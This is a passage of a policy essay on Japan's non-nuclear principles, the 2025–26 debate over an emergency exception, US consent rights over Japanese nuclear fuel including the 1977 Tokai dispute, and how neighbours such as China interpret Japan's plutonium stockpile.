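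Historians disagree about whether the 1968 report shows that Sato wanted to preserve the ability to build a bomb. A government can study an option in order to reject it, and Sato's government signed the NPT in 1970. The Defense Agency's 1995 study also advised against a bomb.

On both occasions, however, the officials rejected nuclear weapons because they judged that Japan would be worse off with them. That is a solid reason for restraint while the judgement holds, perhaps a better one than a promise. But it depends on conditions outside Japan's control, above all American protection, so a later study could reach a different conclusion.

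On the Japanese government's own interpretation, it would not have to amend the constitution to acquire nuclear weapons. Article 9 renounces war, but governments have held since the 1950s that it permits the minimum force needed for self-defence, and that nuclear weapons could in theory fall within that limit. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi took this position in 1957, and the cabinet repeated it in 2016, adding that Japan's policy was to have no nuclear weapons at all. Both statements were answers to legal questions and announced no plan to acquire nuclear weapons.

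### "National security" in the Basic Act

In June 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the Diet passed a law creating a new nuclear regulator. An appendix to the law also added a paragraph to the Basic Act. The paragraph requires Japan to ensure nuclear safety with the aim of protecting lives, health, property and the environment, and "contributing to the national security of the country".

According to Arms Control Law's *Japan's Nuclear Law and National Security* (2012), the media apparently missed the change at first, but it then caused controversy in Japan and the region. Critics feared it could provide cover for military work. Masayoshi Yoshino, an LDP member who had helped initiate the wording, said nobody had military use in mind. He explained that the new regulator was taking over the job of keeping nuclear material from weapons builders and terrorists. The minister for nuclear policy,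 Goshi Hosono, said "security" here meant preventing proliferation. The physicist Michiji Konuma asked why the drafters had not written that instead.

The text mostly supports the government. The phrase describes the aims of nuclear safety, and the paragraph before it still limits all use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, so a cabinet could hardly claim that the new words authorised a bomb. Konuma was right, though, that the drafters could easily have been clearer. How the Diet made the change may be a better reason for concern than the wording, since it altered the country's basic nuclear law with little debate, in a bill about something else.

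The government may soon have to decide how far "peaceful purposes" extends. Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026) reported that government advisers were likely to recommend deciding whether to develop and introduce nuclear-powered submarines. A submarine's reactor is not a weapon, but it is hard to describe as a civilian use of nuclear energy.

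### The debate since December 2025

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had wanted for years to revise the third principle. According to *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (Takahashi 2026), she objected as a minister in 2022 to the sentence in the National Security Strategy promising that the policy would not change. In November 2025 she avoided a question in parliament about whether she would keep the pledge in full.

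The following month, a senior official advising her on security said Japan should have nuclear weapons. He called this a personal opinion, but it caused an uproar, according to *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026). In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said Japan could not avoid the topic of nuclear weapons. He pointed out that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, France had strengthened its nuclear forces and Finland had agreed to the deployment of nuclear weapons on its territory.

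Johnson writes that serving ministers rarely raise the subject, but it had happened before. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the LDP's policy chief called for a thorough debate about possessing nuclear weapons, and Foreign Minister Taro Aso agreed that discussion was important. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had just reaffirmed that Japan would not acquire them, and the policy did not change.

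The debate had a practical purpose in 2026 because the government was rewriting the National Security Strategy and two related defence documents. In June the Japan Innovation Party, the LDP's junior coalition partner, proposed a "realistic review" of the ban on introduction. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a Mainichi newspaper report that Takaichi's office had encouraged the party to "go a step further" because the LDP could not say such things itself. The claim comes from one unnamed source in the party, but if it is true, some of the pressure on the prime minister came from her own staff.

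Takaichi said at the Hiroshima and Nagasaki commemorations in August that Japan maintained the principles, but would not promise that the new documents would affirm them. In October she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

The likely compromise became public in November, when Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that the government was considering keeping all three principles but adding an exception for emergencies. The exception would be based on what Okada told a parliamentary committee in March 2010, when he was dealing with the secret agreements. He said that if Japan's security could not be ensured without a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day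 would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain its decision to the public.

The idea is therefore not new, and Kommersant reports that Japanese governments already approach the third principle in Okada's way. But the new text could go further. Okada was talking about a temporary visit by a ship, whereas "entry" might also cover aircraft or storage on land. He also left the whole decision, and the political risk, to the government facing the emergency. An exception already written into the national strategy would make that decision easier for a minister to justify.

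The government was also thinking of dropping a sentence about observing the principles when it revised its policy on arms exports, according to an Asahi newspaper report relayed in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The sentence also says that Japan will not become a military power that threatens other countries. Dropping it would have no legal effect on nuclear weapons, but some people in the ruling party doubted that it was wise.

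The emergency exception also met resistance. The government's expert panel drafted a report that called for keeping the basic philosophy of the principles. At an LDP meeting on 1 December, several members were cautious about the exception, according to China News Service (2026). Five days later the party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said the exception had not been ruled out.

The government had not adopted the revised strategy by 7 December 2026. Brookings' *Japan's national security*, a collection with articles up to that date, describes it as due later that month. CCTV (4 December 2026) gives 18 December as the target date. The 2022 promise that the policy will not change remains in force until the cabinet approves a new text.

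### Hosting American weapons and building Japanese ones

The adviser who spoke in December 2025 wanted Japan to have its own nuclear weapons, while the exception under discussion a year later would only allow American ones into the country. Both proposals would weaken the same principles, but they would affect Japan's neighbours differently.

If an American warship docked at Yokosuka with nuclear missiles on board, the missiles would use no Japanese plutonium and would remain under American command. Japan would be no closer to having its own bomb, so other countries would have just as much warning before it built one. IAEA inspectors could continue their work as before. The ship might still worry China or North Korea, because it would bring American weapons near their coasts.

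If Japan built nuclear weapons, it would end the whole system of reassurance, and it would need much more than plutonium. Nishida (2025) argues that making the bombs would be far quicker than building nuclear forces that could reliably deter an enemy. He cannot say how large a gap in deterrence would justify the cost of such forces, but thinks it would have to be extremely large, meaning that relations with the United States had broken down and the security treaty had collapsed.

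If Nishida is right, allowing American weapons in might make a Japanese bomb less likely, because it could strengthen the alliance that makes one unnecessary. Opponents can reply that each exception makes the next easier to justify. A Chinese expert quoted by Sun (2026), in *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, warned that weakening the third principle could hollow out Japan's non-nuclear policy. Both effects are possible, but the secret port calls went on for decades without leading to a Japanese bomb, which is some evidence against the idea that allowing American weapons in inevitably leads Japan to build its own.

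Nuclear sharing falls between the two. Under it, the United States would station nuclear weapons in Japan and the two countries would operate them jointly. Japanese forces could gain experience of planning for nuclear weapons, and perhaps of delivering them, which they would not get from a port call.

### The case for an exception and the case against

Supporters of an exception want to make the American promise of extended deterrence more believable. If Japan relies on American nuclear weapons but refuses to let them into the country even in a war, an enemy might doubt that the two allies would act together. The Mainichi report says that one reason for the calls to revise the principle is a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing for use at sea. The missile is expected to have a range of 2,000 to 2,500 km and to enter service after 2032. Submarines carrying it could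 then operate near Japan and call at Yokosuka, which would revive the problem that faded in 1991.

An exception would also be more honest than what Japan did during the Cold War. A government that expects to allow such a visit in a crisis could say so in advance and would have less need to lie about it later.

The military case for a written exception is weaker than it looks. A submarine with missiles of that range can use them without entering a Japanese port, so a visit would mainly serve as a signal or a convenience for the crew. The missile is also at least six years away. Okada's statement already leaves a future government free to permit a visit if the country's survival seems to require it, so a written exception would add little to what Japan could do in an emergency.

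The harm would come sooner. Takahashi argues that hastily dropping the principles would damage Japan's credibility when it campaigns for nuclear disarmament, because they are closely tied to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An exception would be a smaller step, but other governments would still see Japan relax a promise it had called unchanging four years earlier. They might then give less weight to its promises not to make or possess nuclear weapons, which have the same legal standing.

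Most Japanese people want to keep the principles. The Asahi figures below come from Johnson, the Kyodo figures come from Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*, and the public broadcaster NHK's figures come from the Russian outlet Sputnik (2026).

| Poll in 2026 | Keep the principles | Other answers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Asahi, April | 75% | 21% wanted to revise them |
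| Kyodo and its member newspapers, June and July | 76% | 77% opposed nuclear sharing |
| NHK, July | 59% | 33% were against keeping them, 8% gave no clear answer |

NHK's figure is about 16 points lower than the others. That gap is far too large to be chance in a poll of 1,205 people, so it probably comes from the wording of the question or how the pollsters reached people. Sputnik exaggerated in calling the result an overwhelming majority, since a third of those asked disagreed.

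The polls suggest that a government would still lose public support if it abandoned the principles altogether. They are weaker evidence about the plan that ministers were discussing, because the reported questions did not cover whether people would accept a brief wartime visit by a nuclear-armed American ship.

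## American control over Japan's nuclear fuel

Japan could repeal its own laws, drop its pledges and leave the NPT without anyone's consent. It has less freedom over its nuclear fuel, because the United States, as supplier, set conditions on most of it. In 1977 the United States used those conditions to delay a nearly finished plutonium plant. In 1988 it gave Japan permission to reprocess fuel for the next three decades.

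### How the conditions follow the fuel

The two governments set out the present conditions in their *Agreement for Cooperation* (1987), which took effect in 1988. The conditions cover uranium and equipment from the United States, and also any plutonium that forms when a Japanese reactor burns the uranium. Japan needs American agreement to:

- reprocess the spent fuel
- choose where to store separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium
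- send the material to another country
- enrich the uranium to 20 per cent or more

Japan may not use any of it in explosives or "for any military purpose". That would also rule out using it to fuel the nuclear-powered submarines that government advisers have been discussing.

Some fuel is subject to the conditions of several countries at once, as when an American plant enriches Canadian uranium. At the end of 2025, by the Nuclear Regulation Authority's count, American conditions applied to about 150 of the 213 tonnes of plutonium in Japan, nearly all of it in spent fuel, and to about 16,100 of the 22,500 tonnes of enriched uranium.

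If Japan broke the agreement, ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA or exploded a nuclear device, the United States could stop cooperating and demand its material back. It would first have to consult Japan and consider the economic effects, and it would have to pay the market price for the material. Nobody could quickly ship 16,000 tonnes of uranium, much of it in spent fuel, across the Pacific, so the right of return is probably less useful than the threat to stop supplies and withdraw consent to reprocessing. Without that consent, the Rokkasho plant could not lawfully reprocess most of Japan's spent fuel. The pools at power stations would keep filling, and reactors with nowhere to put their spent fuel would eventually have to shut down.

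The United States has lost some of its power as a supplier of fresh fuel. In the previous *Agreement for Cooperation* (1968), it agreed to supply all the enriched uranium needed by the Japanese power reactors on an agreed list. In 2025, just under a third of Japan's imports of enriched uranium came from the United States, according to the Authority's figures. Japan could probably replace American fuel in time, but the existing conditions would still apply to the fuel it already has.

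The American controls would also outlast Japan's membership of the NPT. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the 1988 agreement would oblige Japan and the United States to arrange equivalent safeguards at once, even if one of them had ended the agreement. A Japanese government set on building a bomb could refuse, but it would then be breaking an agreement with the country that protects it, just when it had most reason to worry about its security.

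### The Tokai dispute of 1977

According to the U.S. State Department's November 1980 briefing paper, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, the United States had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the Tokai plant. India's nuclear test in 1974 made Washington more worried about reprocessing. When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, Tokai was almost ready to start reprocessing American-origin fuel. Under the 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess such fuel at home only if both governments determined that safeguards would work there, so Carter could stop the plant by withholding his agreement.

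His officials were worried mainly about other countries. In *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) warned that Brazil, Pakistan or India might demand the same treatment, and that American companies might want to open their own reprocessing plant at Barnwell. They added that even technically perfect safeguards could not solve the problem, because a state might end them. William Burr, who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), found nothing in the records he had seen on whether American officials suspected Japan of wanting a bomb.

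The dispute built up over the first half of 1977. In February an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). Around the same time, Vice President Walter Mondale visited Tokyo and called reprocessing plants that could make weapons-grade material "simply bomb factories" (Costello, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2003). Mondale was talking about French and German exports, but the government of his host, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda, was about to open a reprocessing plant.

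Fukuda sent a special representative, Ryukichi Imai, to Washington. Imai admitted that plutonium was not yet an economical fuel, but said Japan had to keep developing the technology. He proposed limiting reprocessing to a few advanced powers, including Japan. He also argued that Japan had joined the NPT to gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, which the United States now seemed about to deny it. Fukuda called the issue a matter of life and death. Japan depended heavily on oil from the Middle East, and the Arab embargo of 1973 was still recent.

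At talks in June, American negotiators asked whether Tokai could run without producing pure plutonium. Engineers from both countries spent two weeks examining 14 alternatives and found some that looked feasible, but none that was foolproof. The main candidate was *coprocessing*, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. On 12 July the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned in a telegram that the damage to relations would be "long lasting, severe, and widespread". Carter wrote on the telegram that he would personally speed up a compromise.

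Smith and his colleagues gave the president three ways to let the Tokai reprocessing plant operate. The cost depended on how much uranium was mixed with the plutonium and on whether Japan could get plutonium elsewhere in the meantime.

| How Tokai would run | Extra cost to Japan | Main drawback for Washington |
|---|---|---|
| As designed, with a limited amount of American fuel, while testing better safeguards | About $15 million | It could encourage other countries to reprocess |
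| As designed at first, with limited fuel, then as a coprocessing experiment | $49–380 million | Japan would still separate pure plutonium for a time |
| With coprocessing only, after rebuilding | $57–400 million | Japan would probably refuse |

Coprocessing was a weak safeguard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the White House that a country with a suitable plant might separate the plutonium from the mixture within days. But coprocessing gave Carter a way to approve Tokai without appearing to approve ordinary reprocessing.

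In August he chose the compromise in the middle row. His instructions, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, required Japan to say publicly that it was too early to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors. Japan also had to separate only as much plutonium as its research on advanced reactors needed, postpone any major step toward a larger plant, and give the IAEA every opportunity to inspect Tokai, including continuously. The negotiator could ask for a blended product but was not to insist on one.

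Japan then asked for a two-year delay in the decision on coprocessing. In return, it offered to delay building a plant to convert Tokai's plutonium solution into oxide powder, although it had already paid a West German firm $5 million toward the plant. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, considered this an important concession because Japan could not make Tokai's plutonium into fuel without the plant.

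The two governments agreed in September that Tokai could reprocess 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel and that Japan would store the plutonium for two years instead of converting it. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, Japan also accepted that plutonium "poses a serious proliferation danger".

The limit still allowed Japan to separate enough plutonium for weapons. Even if the fuel were only 0.5 per cent plutonium, 99 tonnes would yield about 500 kg, or some 60 significant quantities. The compromise mainly let Carter present Tokai as an experiment and an exception. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him in August that the key question was how to make an exception without badly damaging the wider policy. Takeda (2010) places the talks in a decade when the two governments were trying to settle disputes so they could cooperate on larger matters.

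Carter also started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to find alternatives to reprocessing. It found none that the other governments would accept, and the two-year arrangement at Tokai had to continue. By November 1980 the plant had processed about 79 tonnes and was expected to reach its limit within months. The American and Japanese governments signed a new *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981) the following October. By then a Japanese official had told the Americans that converting the main plant to coprocessing would be difficult. Japan now blends plutonium with uranium after separating it, which is close to what Carter's negotiator had permission to seek.

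### Thirty years' permission in advance

In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required American approval for any reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. Japan also had to ask each time it wanted to send such fuel to Britain or France. Mansfield reported that Japan found the procedure embarrassing.

Gerard Smith proposed in 1980 that close allies should get general permission lasting several years. He thought obstructing Japan would do "major damage" to relations with little benefit to non-proliferation, since Tokai already enabled Japan to produce weapons material. Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, disagreed. He predicted that three planned plants in Japan and Western Europe would create a surplus of several hundred tonnes of plutonium by 2000. He also believed Smith underestimated American leverage. The United States controlled virtually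 all the fuel for Japan's planned second plant, so strict use of its consent rights could make the plant a doubtful investment.

Oplinger was right about the direction, at least for Japan. Japan's breeder reactors failed to create the expected demand for plutonium, and the country's stock later passed 47 tonnes. But Carter lost the election in November 1980, and the Reagan administration eventually gave Japan the kind of permission Smith had wanted.

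The 1988 US-Japan agreement requires both governments' consent for reprocessing, and an implementing agreement gives that consent in advance for as long as the main agreement lasts. The consent covered Tokai and the British and French plants, and Japan could add plants it had not yet built, such as Rokkasho, just by notifying the United States. The United States then had 30 days to reply, and could only confirm that it had received the notice. It could suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstance" and for the shortest time necessary.

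GAO (1988), the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that this was unlawful. Before approving reprocessing in a country without nuclear weapons, American officials had to give most weight to *timely warning*, meaning whether they would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. GAO argued that nobody could judge timely warning for the next 30 years, because Japan's skills, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries might all change. It noted that Japan already had the expertise and material for a bomb, but accepted an earlier analysis by the State and Energy departments that Japan would still need special equipment it lacked.

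GAO objected only to some kinds of advance permission. The United States had let Sweden, Norway and Finland send fuel to Britain and France for 30 years, but those three countries still needed separate approval to bring the plutonium home. GAO suggested that the United States could agree on terms with Japan beforehand and then approve each request through a quick procedure. This would have given Japan predictable rules and still let the United States review each transfer.

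The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the defence secretary also opposed the agreement, as did majorities of the two congressional committees responsible for foreign affairs. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* pointed out that the existing agreement would not expire until 2003, and that Congress had asked for new agreements to tighten American control. The critics had a good case, because the new text gave Washington clear rights of consent but the accompanying document granted most of those consents immediately.

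Opponents could not stop the agreement, however. Congress would have had to pass a resolution of disapproval, and the Senate rejected one in March 1988. They did get the administration to abandon a plan to fly plutonium from Europe to Japan. When Japan later prepared a shipment, six American agencies reviewed its transport plan, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The United States could halt such a shipment only if it threatened national security and significantly increased the risk of proliferation.

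### The stockpile and the 2018 extension

The agreement's initial 30-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government moved to end it, so it continued automatically, and either can now end it with six months' notice.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, objects in *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again* that automatic extension in effect made the permission to reprocess permanent. The permission has lasted so far, but Washington can now threaten to end the agreement with six months' notice. Before 2018, it could end the agreement early only if Japan had committed a serious breach. If the United States left now, the requirement for American consent would survive but the advance permission would lapse, so Japan might have to ask for approval case by case again. Japan could object that the duty to make long-term arrangements also survives,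 so the legal position would be open to argument.

Washington had been uneasy about the stockpile for some years. At a summit in The Hague in March 2014, Japan joined the United States in a statement encouraging other countries to consider how to minimise plutonium, which was hard to reconcile with the size of Japan's own stock. NPEC's director later signed a joint statement warning that many people in neighbouring countries were deeply concerned about the stock and about plans to separate up to eight more tonnes a year at Rokkasho.

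Two weeks after the extension, Japan promised to reduce its plutonium. The National Security Archive cites a Reuters report that pressure from the United States and China influenced the decision, and other accounts that the foreign minister, Taro Kono, played a key part. The expiry date gave Washington an obvious occasion to press Japan. But the internal record is not public, so it is unclear whether American officials threatened to end the agreement or merely let Japan worry that they might.

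### Research materials sent to the United States

Japan also gave up 331 kg of research plutonium, which left the country in 2016 after the United States agreed in 2014 to accept it. This was less than 1 per cent of Japan's stock, but about 41 significant quantities. Removal reassures in a way that inspections and pledges cannot, because a later Japanese government cannot use material that is no longer in the country.

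The 2026 shipment did less for non-proliferation. On 7 May the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, announced in *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) that Japan had sent it 1.7 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched beyond the level of ordinary power-station fuel but to less than 20 per cent. The uranium had belonged to the Fast Critical Assembly, a Japanese research facility that has shut down. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) dates the transfer to late March and traces it to a statement of intent that the two sides signed in November 2023.

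The announcement called the shipment a "huge nonproliferation win", but a weapons programme would normally enrich such uranium much further before using it. The NNSA gave at least as much attention to the fuel it would provide for new American reactors. The transfer is good evidence that the two governments still cooperate closely. Because Washington had a commercial reason to want the uranium, the transfer does little to show that American officials were worried about it.

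### What calmed Washington

American officials have at different times had three reasons to worry less about Japan's plutonium. They learned what Japan was doing from inspectors and published accounts. The United States had some control over it through its rights as a supplier. And extended deterrence, the American promise to defend Japan, reduced Japan's need for a bomb.

The timing counts against openness as the main reason Washington let Japan reprocess its fuel. In 1988 Washington made its largest concession, agreeing to 30 years of reprocessing. Japan had by then accepted full IAEA safeguards, but it did not yet publish its plutonium accounts or allow the wider access of the Additional Protocol. The last two measures may have reassured American officials later, but they cannot explain the 1988 decision. Inspection was still necessary, because the 1988 agreement requires IAEA safeguards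 on all nuclear material in Japan. Japan's good record also made the agreement easier to defend in Congress.

Control over each request was probably not what made Washington feel safe, since it gave up most of that control for so long. The State Department knew in 1977 how strong its position as a supplier was, but it also knew from Mansfield that using it could do damage. American leverage limited Tokai, delayed the conversion plant and slowed the larger plant that followed. It probably also contributed to the promise of 2018, but none of these changes to the programme removed Japan's ability to build a bomb.

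The declassified assessments give most support to the alliance as the source of reassurance. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1974 that Japan was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons and could do so within a few years, but they disagreed about how likely this was. The CIA and the intelligence branches of the State Department and the army thought it highly unlikely unless American security guarantees collapsed and Japan faced a significant new threat. They based this judgement on what Japan would want, and made it before Japan had ratified the NPT or accepted full safeguards.

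Later officials reasoned similarly. A 1980 options paper proposed easier terms for countries with "no demonstrable proliferation risk", a large electricity grid and an advanced nuclear programme, which in practice meant Japan and Western Europe. Smith openly defended treating Japan differently from Iraq or Libya. GAO listed a security agreement with the United States among the factors officials could consider when judging the risk of reprocessing.

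Toki notes that Japan's 1976 defence programme relied on the American deterrent against nuclear threats. *Dynamic institutionalization*, a 2019 study of Japan's nuclear policy, rejects the idea that Japan is hedging. It attributes the country's restraint to a calculation that American protection serves Japan best as long as that protection is credible.

This explanation also has limits. South Korea is also an American ally, but the United States has refused to let it reprocess as Japan does, so an alliance alone was not enough. The Reagan administration's records of its negotiations with Japan were still classified in 2017, and they might show that it cared more about trade or energy than about deterrence. Oplinger and his colleagues objected to Japan's plutonium because of the surplus and the example it would set, and a promise to defend Japan addressed neither concern.

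Most likely, safeguards made Japan's programme acceptable, the alliance made it seem safe, and American leverage restrained it only slightly. If so, the US government should worry more about Japanese doubts over American protection than about a few extra tonnes of plutonium, even if inspectors account for all the plutonium.

### The contrast with Iran

Iran, which could also move toward a bomb by enriching uranium, faced sanctions and then attack. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement after years of concealing nuclear work, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In its statement for that year, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about the material at some of the attacked sites, including highly enriched uranium, because inspectors could not verify it. The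 IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Japan in the same statement.

Iran differed from Japan in its relations with the United States as well as in its safeguards record. It had no American security guarantee to make a bomb unnecessary, and American governments had treated it as an adversary since 1979. The comparison therefore cannot show how the United States would have treated an ally that hid nuclear work on Iran's scale, or an adversary with an inspection record as good as Japan's.

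## How China and the Koreas read Japan's capability

The United States could rely on its alliance with Japan and its rights as a supplier. China and the two Koreas have no comparable influence over Japan's plutonium, so they depend on the IAEA's yearly finding, Japan's published accounts, and whatever their own intelligence services learn.

### What a clean inspection can tell a suspicious neighbour

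Suppose an official in a neighbouring country thinks Japan is probably peaceful, but might be hedging or even secretly diverting plutonium. The official then learns that inspectors have found nothing wrong. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What Japan might be doing | Belief before the report | Chance of a clean report | Belief after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use only | 70% | 98% | 73% |
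| Hedging | 25% | 98% | 26% |
| Diverting plutonium | 5% | 20% | 1% |

To get the last column, the official multiplies each belief by the chance of a clean report and divides by the total. For diversion:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20) = 0.010 ÷ 0.941 ≈ 1%

After the report, the official has almost no fear of diversion but thinks hedging is slightly more likely than before. A hedging government has hidden nothing and broken no rule, so it passes inspection as easily as a peaceful one. The official therefore still thinks peaceful use is 2.8 times as likely as hedging.

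Stricter inspections would hardly change this. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of diversions instead of 80 per cent, a clean report would lower the probability the official assigns to diversion to about 0.3 per cent, but the probability assigned to hedging would still be 26 per cent. Years of clean reports could not lower the second figure further. They would also be weaker evidence against diversion than one might expect, because a trick that fooled the inspectors once would probably fool them again.

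A government that starts out more suspicious will stay more suspicious. If the official had begun with 30 per cent for peaceful use, 50 per cent for hedging and 20 per cent for diversion, the same report would raise the probability of hedging to about 59 per cent. Two governments can therefore accept the same IAEA finding and still disagree about Japan's intentions.

To learn whether Japan is hedging, the official needs evidence that is more likely if Japan is hedging than if it is peaceful, or the reverse. Suppose a minister calls for a debate on nuclear weapons, which is three times as likely in a given year if Japan is not purely peaceful (30 per cent against 10). The official's belief that Japan is hedging would rise from 26 to about 51 per cent. If Japan instead gave up a large part of its plutonium, and a peaceful government was three times as likely to do that, the belief would fall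 from 26 to about 11 per cent. On these assumptions, one such speech or plutonium shipment would change the official's view of Japan's intentions far more than any number of inspections.

### Whether Japan is hedging

Scholars who have studied Japan's programme also disagree about whether it is hedging. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022), a report for a French defence ministry institute, reviews the main positions. The political scientist Ariel Levite defines hedging as a strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain" a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years, and calls Japan the clearest example. Samuels and Schoff agree that Japan hedges, citing a 1969 foreign ministry study that said the country needed to keep its latent capability. In their view, Japan has since consistently relied on American protection while preserving an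 alternative in case that protection fails.

Albessard thinks Japan also uses its latency as leverage. China and North Korea may behave more cautiously if they believe that pushing Japan too far could lead it to build a bomb, and the United States has a reason to strengthen its guarantees so that Japan never wants one. Analysts have often estimated that Japan would need six months to a year to build a first weapon. The Epsilon space rocket is a possible means of delivery. It uses solid fuel, so crews can store it loaded and launch it quickly, and one specialist believes Japan could convert it into a ballistic missile.

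This kind of leverage works against reassurance, because it depends on other governments believing that Japan might build a bomb, while Japan accepts inspections and repeats its pledges to convince them that it won't. Albessard's evidence that Japan cultivates the ambiguity on purpose is also fairly weak. He relies largely on politicians' remarks and on the military potential of civilian programmes, and he says he will leave the question of intention to historians, even though his claim depends on it. Washington may worry about a Japanese bomb, and treat Japan better because of it, without anyone in Tokyo having planned this.

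Other scholars explain the plutonium programme by how Japan is governed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that any major change needs the agreement of many bodies, including the prime minister's office, the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry ministry, the regulator and the power companies. Their conflicting aims make reprocessing hard to end and would make a weapons programme even harder to start. The historian Akira Kurosaki doubts that the government's stated wish for a weapons potential had much influence, and thinks the capability survived partly through inaction by nuclear officials and scientists. *Dynamic institutionalization* attributes the programme's survival mainly to domestic politics and the lack of a permanent solution for spent fuel, which keep old policies in place after their original reasons have gone.

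Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Dynamic institutionalization* limits hedging to what a government does deliberately to make a later weapons programme easier. Under Levite's definition, a country can qualify as a hedger by appearing to keep the option open. So even if both sides agreed on every fact, Japan could be a hedger under Levite's definition but not under the stricter one.

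The details of the stockpile favour the domestic explanation. Samuels and Schoff themselves wrote that Japan had far more plutonium than any plausible weapons programme would need, so a wish for weapons cannot explain the size of the stock. A government that wanted the plutonium for bombs would hardly keep 78 per cent of it in Britain and France. It also would not have willingly sent its research plutonium, much of it weapons-grade, to the United States in 2016.

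None of this rules out more modest hedging. Hedging would require only a small part of the plutonium now in Japan, and the 1969 study is evidence that some officials valued the option. Most likely, Japan keeps reprocessing for domestic reasons and some of its leaders have been glad of the capability that comes with it.

### China's complaints in 2014

China has criticised the programme since the early 2000s, according to Albessard. Its complaints became much more prominent in February 2014, after reports that Japan was resisting an American request to return the roughly 331 kg of research plutonium. On 17 February a foreign ministry spokeswoman expressed "grave concerns" about it. China also urged Japan to explain what it would do about its surplus, according to Burnie and Schneider's *China calls on Japan to return weapons grade plutonium* (2014).

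Four days later the spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said China had "lodged representations" (made a formal diplomatic protest), according to Xinhua's *Japan urged to explain nuclear material storage* (2014). The complaint soon widened. China Daily's *Japan's pro-nuke voices worry world* (2014) quoted Hua asking the Japanese government to clarify its position on calls in Japan for nuclear weapons. Beijing Review (2014) reported her plutonium remarks alongside her criticism of Japan for whitewashing its history of aggression.

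China then took the matter to the IAEA. According to an editorial in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, China expressed its concern privately and Russia echoed it, while the American representative dismissed worries about how Japan was handling the material. Reuters (2014) reported that the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said there was no reason for concern that Japan would divert the plutonium to weapons. But China's semi-official media repeated their concerns within days, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American think tank. Amano was a former Japanese diplomat, which may have made it easier for China to discount his statement.

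The Carnegie commentary attributed the timing to politics, because Japan's stock of weapons-grade material suited China's argument that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe meant to rearm the country and threaten its neighbours. This is plausible because the plutonium had been in Japan since the Cold War and Washington had been asking for it since 2010. But the reports that Japan was resisting the request were new, and they would have worried many governments.

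Japan agreed in March 2014 to hand the material over. In *China Frets Over Japanese Nuclear Program*, Hui Zhang of Harvard's Belfer Center called this an important victory for nuclear security, but noted that Japan still had 9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 35 tonnes in Europe. A specialist at a Chinese state think tank, writing in Beijing Review, asked Japan to postpone opening Rokkasho and gradually eliminate its surplus under international verification. He claimed the plant could produce 9 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 2,000 bombs. That is 4.5 kg per bomb, little more than half a significant quantity.

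China's new demands were sensible, although one could accuse it of raising them as soon as Japan had met the old one. The plutonium Japan had returned was less than 1 per cent of its stock. Postponing a plant that it did not urgently need would have given its neighbours better evidence of its intentions than another clean inspection.

Zhang noted that concern in China grew later in 2014, when Japan was found to have left 640 kg of plutonium out of its published figures. In this case the criticism followed a real mistake in Japan's accounts. Chinese specialists continued to work on the subject after the dispute over the 331 kg ended, and in 2015 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the China Institute of Nuclear Information and Economics published a *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials*.

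### The campaign of 2026

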